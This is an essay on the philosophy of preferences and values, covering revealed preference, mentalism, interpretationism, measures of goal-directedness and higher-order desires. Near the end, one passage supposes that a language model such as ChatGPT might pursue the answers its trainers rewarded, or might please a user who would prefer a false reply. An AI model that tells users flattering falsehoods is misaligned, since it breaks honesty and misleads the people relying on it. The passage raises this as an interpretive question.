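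His argument depends on a distinction between three motives, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A self-interested person aims at her own welfare, which depends only on the goods she enjoys herself. Suppose Ana pays extra for coffee from a grower who treats his workers well. If the thought of mistreated workers would spoil a cheaper cup for her, she is acting from sympathy, because their welfare affects hers. If she would enjoy the cheaper cup just as much and have money left over, but pays extra only because she thinks it is wrong to buy from a grower who mistreats his workers, she is acting from commitment. In that case she chooses the expensive coffee even though the cheaper one would be better for her welfare, so no single ranking can represent both her choices and her welfare.

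Sen proposed a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Ana could have one ranking of coffees by taste and cost and another that also takes account of the workers. She could think it better to act on the second ranking, even in a week when she shops by the first.

Hausman keeps the single ranking but does not treat it as a measure of well-being. Ana's concern for the workers is one of the considerations in her total ranking, so if she buys the expensive coffee, she prefers it. That doesn't show whether buying it makes her better off. In his own example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate, although she is rightly convinced that this will make no difference to her own interests. He also argues that using several concepts of preference would sacrifice the simplicity that makes the economic theory of choice useful.

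Sen and Hausman therefore agree that a ranking that fits all of a person's choices may not measure her welfare. They disagree about whether a theory of choice should separate her motives. Knowing that Ana ranks the expensive coffee first may be enough to predict her shopping. But her total ranking would be the same whether she bought the coffee for the taste or for the workers' sake, and someone who asks what she values usually wants to know her reason. Hausman himself says that treating preferences as total is a very poor choice for anyone who wants to understand how people deliberate.

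### Preferences as unobserved causes

The comparison between preferences and electrons rests on Dietrich and List's view that scientists should provisionally believe in something they can't see if their best theories could not be true without it, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The theories of particle physics, for example, required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it. Dietrich and List argue that practically all microeconomic theories contain a relation or function that plays the role of preferences. If economics is a normal science, economists should take preferences to be real as well.

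Dietrich and List argue that beliefs and preferences are mental as well as real by appealing to the roles they play. Beliefs represent the world from the agent's point of view, and preferences motivate her to act. The argument needs only the claim that playing such a role is a good sign of a mental state, rather than the full functionalist view, so it still works if mental states also have a conscious side that the role leaves out.

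Someone who shares Clarke's view of economic models could question the first step, asking why an economist should believe the preference ranking exists when a physicist doesn't believe the frictionless plane does. Dietrich and List answer that a theory can describe a real thing in simplified form, as physicists do when they model a planet. That is true, but it doesn't show whether a preference ranking is a simplified description of something real or a useful fiction like the frictionless plane.

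An example from Sen gives mentalists a better argument. A man who picks the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple at a dinner party, and politely takes the medium one. If the large apple has already gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he takes medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. He may be ranking each apple together with the situation in which he takes it. He might instead want the biggest apple but follow a rule against taking it in company, or he might be trying to win his host's approval.

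All these explanations fit what he did at the party. As Dietrich and List point out, they attribute different thoughts and experiences to him, so we would expect different truthful answers if we asked him why he chose as he did. They may also lead to different predictions about situations we haven't observed. Revealed preference theorists can use these predictions, since their view counts hypothetical choices. But if two explanations agree about every choice the guest would ever make, a mentalist can still say that only one of them is correct, while a revealed preference theorist has to say that they attribute the same preferences to him.

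Treating preferences as mental states doesn't mean that brain science will replace them. Dietrich and List ask how we would explain a cat turning up in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We could try to trace the path from its senses through its nerves to its muscles, or we could say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If we then let it smell food in the living room, the second explanation immediately predicts where it will go next, whereas we would hardly know how to adjust the first. The cat's beliefs and desires may depend entirely on its brain, but a description of its neurons would include a vast amount of detail that doesn't help explain where it went.

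### One preference, many mechanisms

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, agrees that preferences are real and help explain choices, but denies that they are always mental. He considers them dispositions, like the solubility of salt. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing the chemistry behind it, which he calls the causal basis of the disposition. Preferences differ from solubility because their triggers include the agent's beliefs, as with the two friends at the pizzeria.

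The same disposition can have different causal bases. Suppose Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers it to him, he refuses because of a gut feeling. The time after that, his stomach doesn't react, but he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza. By the third time, he refuses out of habit. Guala says that Tony has the same preference throughout, even though a different process produced each refusal.

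Everything in Tony's case belongs to psychology, but Guala argues that this isn't always so. He compares someone buying a car with a university committee hiring a lecturer. The buyer judges three cars by comfort, speed and price, and the committee has three members who each rank three candidates. If we call both the cars and the candidates X, Y and Z, the two cases look the same:

| Buyer's criterion | Committee member | Best | Middle | Worst |
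|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Member 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Member 2 | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Member 3 | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, the buyer compares the cars in pairs and picks the one that is better on more criteria. The university's rules require the committee to compare the candidates in pairs and vote. In both cases X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time by two to one, so both the buyer and the committee have intransitive preferences.

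The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, and she might escape it by weighing the criteria against each other. The committee's cycle comes from its voting procedure. Each member's ranking is already transitive, so teaching them to think more carefully would not help, but changing the voting rules might. Guala concludes that we need institutions rather than psychology to explain the structure of the committee's preferences.

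Guala also attributes preferences to much simpler agents. When laboratory mice have to work for different types of water, the amounts they obtain fit a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. He takes such systematic responses to benefits and drawbacks as evidence that an animal has preferences "in the genuine sense of the term".

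A functionalist could respond that crabs and committees have mental states too. Guala thinks this would be of little use to scientists unless a single science of the mind could explain all these preferences, and he doubts that one could. We need sociology to explain a committee's preferences, engineering to explain a robot's and psychology to explain a person's. He admits that his dispute with functionalists is partly about the word "mental".

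Hausman finds Guala's argument compelling and accepts that mentalism applies only to human preferences. If preferences are dispositions, a committee can have them without having a mind of its own, but it doesn't follow that the committee cares about anything.

### Coffee on quiet mornings, tea before meetings

Even for people, the preferences in economic models are not obviously states of mind. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, compares them with the beliefs and desires we use in everyday explanations. One morning, a woman drinks coffee because she likes its taste better than tea's. The next morning, she drinks tea to stay calm for an important meeting. Two simple desires explain her choices, one for the taste of coffee and one for staying calm.

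In decision theory, however, she can't rank coffee above tea one day and tea above coffee the next unless her preferences have changed. To represent her as consistent, we have to divide the options by circumstance, so that she prefers coffee on mornings without a meeting and tea on mornings with one. We may need to divide them further, by whether she is running late or whether there is enough coffee left for her flatmate. Yet on the morning without a meeting, she probably didn't think about meetings at all. Thoma argues that people often lack attitudes this detailed, even when they act intentionally and for good reasons.

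She concludes that we should read the preferences in the model as descriptions of choice and use them to work out the simpler desires behind them. If the woman switches to tea whenever she has a meeting, we can guess she wants to stay calm. The detailed preferences help us find this explanation, but they aren't part of it.

Beck replies that a functional state need not be conscious or have the same content as an everyday desire. Economic theory could determine what role a preference plays, just as psychological theories do for other mental states. The woman's preference could then be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings. Part of that mechanism is present but inactive on quiet mornings.

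Thoma anticipates an argument like this and objects that it adds nothing to the explanation. If the preference is whatever makes the woman choose as she does, we might as well just describe her choices. Beck answers that a whole set of preferences rules out many possible mechanisms. Suppose we had watched her only on quiet mornings and concluded that she always ranks coffee above tea. That conclusion would fit every choice we had seen, but it would be wrong about the mechanism, which also responds to meetings.

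Beck's example works against a theory that counts only the choices people actually make. It is less effective against Thoma, who also counts hypothetical choices and can say that we were wrong about what the woman would drink before a meeting. Beck's better point is that a claim about the mechanism helps explain, as no list of choices can, why her choices on different mornings fit together.

Hausman argues that the problem Thoma raises also affects Thoma's view. We have only seen the woman drink coffee on one day and tea on the next. On a later quiet morning she might have a sore throat and choose tea, which would surprise us however we had interpreted her preferences. Both views idealise when they treat her ranking as independent of context, and we only need to describe the options in enough detail for the question at hand.

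This is right about observed choices. But if there is a fact about what she would drink in every possible situation, including one with a sore throat, then her hypothetical choices can be as detailed as the theory requires. Hausman also replies that a hypothetical choice is not really a choice. To say what she would choose is to make a prediction, which is true now because she is disposed to choose in a certain way if she believed she had those options. He says that a disposition that depends on belief in this way is a mentalist preference.

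Thoma gives good reason to doubt that the preferences in decision theory are the desires people would mention if asked, but she has not ruled out that something in the woman's mind corresponds to them. It may be a set of habits and tendencies that the woman has never thought about, and it would be a stretch to call that a judgement about what is best.

### Evidence other than choices

If preferences are states that cause choices, their other effects could also be evidence of them. Dietrich and List see no reason to limit this evidence in advance, since new instruments have repeatedly allowed scientists to observe things that once seemed purely theoretical. They mention verbal reports, physiological measurements and brain data. We could ask Ana why she buys the expensive coffee, or time her choices. If she reaches for coffee at once but hesitates between tea and juice, she may rank tea and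 juice close together. None of this evidence is infallible, and Ana might say she cares about the workers because that sounds better than admitting she likes the packaging.

Hausman can use the same evidence, and he particularly needs evidence of what people believe. For Guala, information about the causal basis of a disposition helps us describe it correctly, and the useful information depends on the agent. Brain scans might help to explain why Tony avoids pepperoni, but reading the committee's rules would be a better way to understand the committee.

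Prospect theory, an account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is an example of how this works. In their model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and a loss lowers utility more than a gain of the same size raises it. Guala argues that psychology explains why human utility functions have this shape, while the functions still explain choices in much the same way as before. The theory's success is therefore evidence that psychology can improve models of preference, but it doesn't settle whether preferences are mental.

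Different findings would count against each account. Dietrich and List's argument assumes that something in the best theories of choice plays the role of preferences. They accept that these theories need not involve maximising anything, and people may instead use simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough. But if the best theories turned out to consist entirely of such rules, with nothing that played the role of a preference, their argument would fail.

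Hausman's account is harder to test. Suppose Ana sincerely says tea would be better, all things considered, and knows it is on the shelf, yet takes the coffee anyway. She seems to be choosing against her total ranking. But Hausman regards the claim that preferences are total as a decision about how to build models, so experiments cannot refute it. They could show only that the model is a poor guide to cases like Ana's, perhaps because her ranking keeps changing or because habit influences her more than any comparison she makes.

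On Guala's account, if someone's behaviour doesn't respond to costs at all, that would count against explaining it by a preference. He gives the example of a cocaine habit that stays the same whatever the drug costs, though he notes that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive. He also claims that preferences in general are not mental. That claim would be undermined if psychologists developed a single theory that explained the preferences of people, crabs and hiring committees alike.

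## Values as what best makes sense of behaviour

According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that even very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Interpretationists can apply the same test to people, crabs and hiring committees without first needing a single science of the mind.

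When Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, an interpretationist explains this by saying that she wants avocado and believes the paste is avocado. Neither the desire nor the belief explains much without the other. The interpretationist attributes both to Sam because together they fit the rest of her behaviour, such as gasping, putting down the spoon and asking what was in the bowl.

For a revealed preference theorist, Sam's preference is a pattern in her choices, and her beliefs matter only for describing her options. An interpretationist uses her desire to help explain everything she does, including her gasp and her question. Mentalists can accept that explanation, but they also expect to find a state in Sam that causes her choices. An interpretationist need not expect a separate inner state for each desire. Sam could want avocado even if nothing in her brain corresponded to that desire, as long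 as attributing it to her made sense of her behaviour.

### Probabilities and utilities from bets

If Ana tries the office coffee machine, she may think it is likely to work, or she may like coffee so much that a small chance of getting it is enough. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. He assumed that people act to maximise expected utility, and looked for bets that would reveal first their utilities and then their degrees of belief.

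The method starts from a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". For most people, whether a coin lands heads is like this. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to hot water, and we offer her two bets. One gives her coffee on heads and hot water on tails, and the other gives her the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, then, writing P for the probability she gives to heads,

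P × u(coffee) + (1 − P) × u(water) = P × u(water) + (1 − P) × u(coffee).

This simplifies to (2P − 1) × (u(coffee) − u(water)) = 0. Since she prefers coffee to water, u(coffee) − u(water) isn't zero, so P must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that Ramsey's definitions presuppose that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as they do here.

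We can now use the coin to measure utilities. With coffee at 1 and hot water at 0, anything that Ana finds exactly as good as a coin flip between them has a utility of 0.5. Anything as good as a coin flip between that and coffee has a utility of 0.75, and by continuing in this way we can get as close as we like to any point on the scale. Suppose this puts tea at 0.7, as before. If Ana is indifferent between tea and the office machine, which gives only hot water when it fails, the probability she gives to its working is

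(u(tea) − u(water)) / (u(coffee) − u(water)) = 0.7.

The method runs into trouble when the agent cares about the proposition she is betting on. Suppose we offer Ana a free taxi home tomorrow if it rains, or the same taxi if it is dry, and she is indifferent. She may think rain has a 50% chance and value the taxi equally in either case. Or she may think rain has only a 25% chance but value the taxi three times as much in the rain, when the alternative is a wet walk. If we count getting no taxi as 0, both accounts explain her indifference:

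| Chance of rain | Worth of taxi in rain | Worth of taxi when dry | Expected utility of rain bet | Expected utility of dry bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

More bets on the weather would not help. Suppose we halve the probability of rain from 50% to 25% and double the worth of every outcome in the rain. The probability of dry weather then rises from 50% to 75%, and we reduce the worth of every outcome in dry weather by a third. Every bet keeps the same expected utility, because each outcome contributes its probability multiplied by its worth.

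Theorists call utilities that vary in this way state-dependent. Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. We could instead treat a taxi in the rain and a taxi in dry weather as different outcomes, and ask Ana to compare them using the neutral coin. But then the weather would have to depend on the coin toss, and no one can offer her that bet. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott finds much of Ramsey's system attractive but develops a new representation theorem that avoids ethically neutral propositions.

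### Interpreting a whole person

An interpreter can use more than bets. If the forecast Ana read this morning gave a 25% chance of rain, and she complains whenever she gets wet, the second account makes better sense of her. On that account, her belief fits her evidence and her desire is one that most people would understand.

The philosopher Donald Davidson saw a similar problem in language. If a stranger says an unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, we can't tell what he means without assuming something about what he believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that we must work out meanings and beliefs together, and he modelled his approach partly on decision theory.

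Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, sets out the two principles that limit how Davidson's interpreter can understand an agent. The principle of coherence requires her to find a good deal of consistency in the agent, who must mostly pursue his desires in ways that make sense given his beliefs. The principle of correspondence requires her to treat him as responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place. Davidson calls the two together the principle of charity. It applies to desires as well as beliefs, so the interpreter must assume that the agent shares many of her desires or values. The less coherent an agent is, the less definite his beliefs and desires are.

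David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave a fuller list of constraints. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and must work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, not how anyone could discover them in practice, so his question is about what it is to have a desire.

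Two of Lewis's six principles matter most for values. Under his Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl raises his arm, doing so should have at least as much expected utility for him as anything else he could have done. Under the principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to by our standards, with allowances for his different life. In Lewis's improved version, the same set of basic values would have to lead roughly to our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly to Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. The match is only rough because upbringing also shapes people's values. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

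One worry about charity is that it makes other people too much like us. Lewis accepts that an interpreter relies on her own opinions about what is reasonable or good, and asks whether she would do better to rely on opinions she doesn't hold. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much agreement to expect. Davidson thought that people who knew the relevant facts and fully understood each other would agree on their basic values. Lillehammer argues that Davidson's argument supports this only for a limited range of fairly basic values. Davidson himself places questions of fairness and justice far from the values we must attribute to someone to understand him at all. To recognise that Karl is trying to get lunch, we may have to assume that he dislikes hunger, but not that he shares our view of fair taxation.

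Lewis is closer to mentalism than the other interpretationists. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that a scheme of interpretation should identify at least some attitudes with physical states, and that the best scheme is the one that works best for the agent's whole kind. He compares this to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a certain number. In a defective calculator, that state may no longer play its usual role, but Lewis says it still stores the number. Likewise, Karl could desire fame even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests that he does, because he is in the state that amounts to desiring fame in most people.

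### Goals as predictions

Daniel Dennett connected interpretation more directly to prediction. We take what he called the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict what it will do from the laws of physics and what we know about its construction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so we do better to use Newton's laws.

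We can measure how much a goal helps us to predict behaviour. Suppose an animal makes ten turns in a maze, nine of them towards food. The hypothesis that it wants food predicts a turn towards the food with probability 0.9 each time, while a baseline of pure chance gives 0.5. Taking natural logarithms of the probability that each assigns to the whole sequence, we get

goal: 9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 ≈ −3.25
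chance: 10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.93.

The goal hypothesis makes what the animal did about 40 times as probable, a gain of about 3.7 nats (natural-logarithm units).

This is too generous to the goal hypothesis, because we chose 0.9 after seeing the turns. Orseau and colleagues' general formula averages over all possible error rates. If we apply it here, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 110 under the goal hypothesis, and the gain falls to about 2.2 nats (a factor of nine).

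In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use chance as their baseline. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence, making as few other assumptions as possible, and pick the one that best predicts the behaviour. For example, a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats per decision. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. The score doesn't depend on the scale chosen for the utilities. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it, because the score measures only how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

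Orseau and colleagues use a more demanding baseline. They compare agents, which they describe by a goal, with "devices", which they describe by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. Both can make mistakes. The experimenters give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and update using Bayes' rule. The table shows the negative log-probability that each description assigned to several paths, so a lower number means a better prediction:

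| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another; agent has one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path; agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A path can count as purposeful without being efficient. On the slow route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, but the agent description still fits much better than the device description. The triangle that changes direction looks like a device if we assume that agents never change their goals, and like an agent if we allow them to. So the result depends on both the path and the kinds of agents the interpreter considers.

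It also depends on what we allow goals to be about. If a goal can be about the agent's own movements, then anything that behaves predictably can count as perfectly pursuing the goal of moving exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals that concern selected features of the world, such as where the agent ends up. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

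Even then, the goal that best predicts behaviour may not be the one a designer intended. In another of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent could earn a reward by reaching any square in a goal region. As they enlarged the region, the actual reward predicted the agent's behaviour less well, because more ways of behaving would have earned it. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares still predicted its behaviour very well. An interpreter who knew only the agent's movements could reasonably attribute the narrower goal to it.

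### Thermostats and lookup tables

A thermostat is a difficult case for interpretationists because a goal describes its behaviour about as well as a rule does. We can say that it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that it turns on the heating whenever its sensor reads below 20. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact we can apply the intentional stance to. The goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour far better than chance, but no better than the rule does.

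*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some researchers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that they only behave as if they were. The paper studies this "as-if" agency in simple systems, whether or not they lack something that real agents have. This may be enough for a mathematical theory, but it doesn't answer whether the thermostat really wants a warm room.

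An interpretationist could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, in a very thin sense. If we put ice on the sensor, the thermostat will keep heating a room that is already hot, and we could describe this as acting on a false belief. Or she could deny that it wants anything, because a goal explains its behaviour no better than the simple rule that it turns the heating on when the sensor is cold. I think the second answer is closer to how we ordinarily talk about wanting. If the heating breaks down, the thermostat just leaves it switched on, while someone who wants a warm room may light a fire, close the windows or call an engineer, and her desire helps us predict all of these.

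A system can follow fixed rules and still be easiest to understand in terms of a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even when it only reacts to the current position, without searching future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and informative.

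In principle, a giant lookup table could list exactly what Ana would do next after every possible history of inputs. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Nobody could build one, because if Ana could encounter just ten different things at each of a hundred steps, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But an account of what it is to have a desire should apply to imaginary cases too. A machine using the table would buy coffee, hesitate over tea and say that it wished it wanted coffee less, although it only ever looked up the next entry.

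Interpretationists who consider only behaviour have to say that the table wants coffee if Ana does. They can defend this by pointing out that we could predict what the table will do from Ana's desires, but would have no hope of doing so by reading its entries. One problem with this defence is that reading the entries isn't the only mechanical way to predict the table. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we judge descriptions by length alone, we can always turn a description of an agent with a goal into a description of a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out how to pursue the goal. So describing something by its goal can't have an unlimited advantage over describing it mechanically unless we also count the time it takes to calculate a prediction.

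Lewis can resist more easily, because his interpretation starts from all the physical facts. He could say that the table belongs to a different kind from Ana, and that its entries don't play the roles that beliefs and desires play in her. Another reply is that Ana's desires explain the table's behaviour only because somebody must have used facts about her to fill it in. I find this reply more convincing, but accepting it means giving up the idea that predicting behaviour is enough. To explain why the table buys coffee, we have to look at how it works or where it came from.

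### When interpretations tie

If two interpretations make equally good sense of everything an agent does, an interpretationist has no further fact to decide between them. Lewis accepts in his postscripts that if several schemes are tied for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. He suggests that we could then attribute to Karl only what all the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them attributes to him.

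Suppose Ana had no forecast and never said anything about rain, so that nothing favoured either account of her taxi bets. On the cautious approach, she would value a taxi in both kinds of weather, but there would be no fact about whether she valued it more in the rain. On the daring approach, she would value it equally in both and also value it three times as much in the rain. The cautious approach is easier to accept, though a mentalist would say that there is a fact about which she values more and we just don't know it.

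Ties can also arise between what an agent wants and the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate step, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the target. If Ana could become alert only by drinking coffee, her behaviour at the shelf would be at least as good evidence that she wanted coffee as that she wanted to be alert. We might separate the two desires by changing the circumstances, for instance by offering her coffee she knows is decaffeinated. Ties are harder to break if she may also be choosing badly, because a different desire combined with a mistake could then explain the same action.

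*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and says that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. It also questions whether the methods proposed by Orseau and colleagues and others can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. But a system can have many possible interpretations and still have a best one. For example, we can say that a stone wants to follow a parabola, but this tells us nothing that Newton's laws don't. The problem is serious when several interpretations are equally simple and successful.

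Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an interpretationist view on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. On this view, showing that ChatGPT represents the world doesn't settle what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions for having these representations, but they point out that a model's behaviour could still be too disorganised for it to have beliefs and desires.

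Suppose ChatGPT gives someone an accurate recipe for soup. It may be trying to help her, to produce the kind of answer its trainers rewarded, or simply to continue the conversation in a likely way. All three goals would lead to much the same recipe. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative, since that comes close to scoring a system on the goal of doing whatever it does. We would learn more from cases where the three goals lead to different answers, such as when a user would be happier with a false reply. If the model's answers then depended mainly on how the user worded the question, none of the three goals would make much sense of its behaviour, and an interpretationist would have little reason to say that it wanted any of them.

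## Valuing as more than wanting

A heroin addict who keeps buying heroin prefers it to going without, at least in the economist's sense of "prefer". Hausman would say heroin comes first in his total ranking. Yet the addict may say that he doesn't value heroin and hates what it has done to his life. Flanagan describes his own addiction in much this way in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict*. He sincerely told himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, but he kept using. If we take addicts at their word, wanting something and valuing it are different attitudes, and a complete account of someone's preferences could still leave out her values.

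### Wanting without valuing

In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who hates his addiction and fights it, but whose craving is always too strong. This unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that such a man can call what moves him to take the drug "a force other than his own".

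Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. In Watson's view, the player sees no good at all in hurting his opponent, so if we listed how good he thinks each outcome is, the injury wouldn't get even a small positive number to weigh against keeping his friend.

Watson also compares two men who give up sex, though both may want it equally strongly. The first values sex but thinks a celibate life will fulfil him more, so he believes he is giving up something good for something better. The second doesn't value sex, because he thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and he doesn't believe he loses anything by resisting them.

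Unsatisfied desires are unpleasant, so one could object that there is always some reason to satisfy them. Watson accepts that the unpleasantness gives a person a reason, but it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as well. People who value something don't usually think that losing interest in it would be as good as getting it.

People probably rarely want something they don't value at all. More often, they value what they want but want it more than they value it. Suppose Ana thinks a good night's sleep is worth more than a cup of coffee, but still makes herself coffee at midnight. Her choice shows which desire was stronger, but not which thing she values more. Watson points out that "what she most wants" can mean either.

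### Desires about desires

Frankfurt explained the unwilling addict's situation in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The addict's desires to take the drug and to refrain are both first-order. He also wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does, and Frankfurt called this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. Some second-order desires are not volitions. For example, a man curious about what it is like to crave heroin might want to have the craving without wanting it to make him take the drug.

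Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton" addict, who has no second-order volitions. The wanton may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Someone who only saw them buying drugs might not be able to tell them apart. Frankfurt's account explains how the unwilling addict can take the drug intentionally and still act against his own will. He wants to take the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to move him to act.

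Frankfurt was mainly interested in freedom and in what makes someone a person. Lewis turned a similar idea into a definition of valuing. Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* summarises Lewis's view as the claim that to value something is to desire to desire it. The addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it, so on this view he doesn't value it.

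Lewis needed this definition for a larger theory. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first published in 1989, says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. If valuing something meant judging that it is a value, this would be circular. Explaining valuing in terms of desire avoids the circle and also connects value to motivation. (Lewis had a separate, formal argument against treating desires as beliefs about what is good.)

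The definition seems to include too much. The man who is curious about addiction wants to want heroin, but he need not value heroin. Lewis could reply that this man wants the craving only for what it would teach him, and that such cases don't count. The same restriction gives a sensible answer about Ana. If she wishes she liked running only because it would then be easier to stay fit, she values fitness but doesn't yet value running.

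Ana's attitude to coffee is less clear-cut. She wants to want it less, but she may not want to lose her taste for it altogether. It seems fair to say that she values coffee to the degree that she wants to want it, which is less than she actually wants it.

### Why a higher desire should count for more

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order desires are still only desires. If the addict's desires conflict, giving him another one just adds a competitor. Suppose he wants not to want the drug only because his parents taught him to feel ashamed of every pleasure, and he doesn't care whether this second-order desire prevails. He is then a wanton about his second-order desires. If we say that he must also have a third-order desire in favour of the second-order one, we can ask whether he cares if that one prevails, and so on without end.

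Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He replied that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of his first-order desires. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains about what he wants. Watson finds the reply unhelpful if it means only that the person refuses to go any higher. If it means more, the commitment matters rather than the level of the desire, and a person could just as well commit himself to a course of action. Watson thinks people usually do this, asking what is most worth doing before they ask which of their desires they would like to act on.

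Lewis's definition allows a different response, which is to stop at the second order and treat anything higher as an attitude towards one's values. Imagine an addict who wants to want a sober life, but finds the struggle so miserable that he wishes he could stop wanting to want it. On Lewis's definition, he values sobriety and wishes he didn't. If his values were instead his highest-order desires, he wouldn't value sobriety, and nobody could want to value something they didn't already value. But people do seem to want this, for instance when they wish they cared more about their work.

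This explains why we should stop at the second order, but not why second-order desires are more truly a person's own than the desires they are about. Lewis may not need them to be. On his theory, values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so he can allow that someone whose desire comes from shame really is valuing something, though perhaps the wrong thing. This answers the regress but doesn't explain why the unwilling addict sees his craving as an alien force.

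Ordinary judgements about people's "true selves" don't always favour the higher desire. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research showing that when someone rejects her own desire to do something good, people tend to think the desire belongs to her true self. They might say this about a man who has learned to despise foreigners but feels an unwelcome urge to help one. The blog connects this with a general tendency to see whatever is good in a thing as its essence, such as the one valuable idea in an academic paper. So the finding may show more about what the people making these judgements value than about what the man values.

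### Judging something good

Watson's own account starts from what people think is worth doing, an idea he takes from Plato. For Plato, reason judges what is good as well as working out how to get what we already want, and these judgements can move us to act. Other desires, such as hunger and anger, arise whether or not we think their objects are good. In terms of decision theory, reason assigns the initial utilities on Watson's reading of Plato, whereas for David Hume it only calculates with utilities that come from elsewhere.

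Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together they make up her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two systems overlap a great deal, but what motivates the squash player and the addict differs from what they value. A sketch of addiction on the Blog of the APA (2025) is consistent with this distinction. Long-term drug use leaves the addict with a standing disposition to become motivated to take the drug when he encounters something he associates with it. He does not have to judge that taking it would be good.

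Watson asks about cool moments because a strong desire can temporarily change a person's judgement. Someone at a bar may sincerely say that another drink is a good idea, although he didn't think so before the evening began and won't think so tomorrow.

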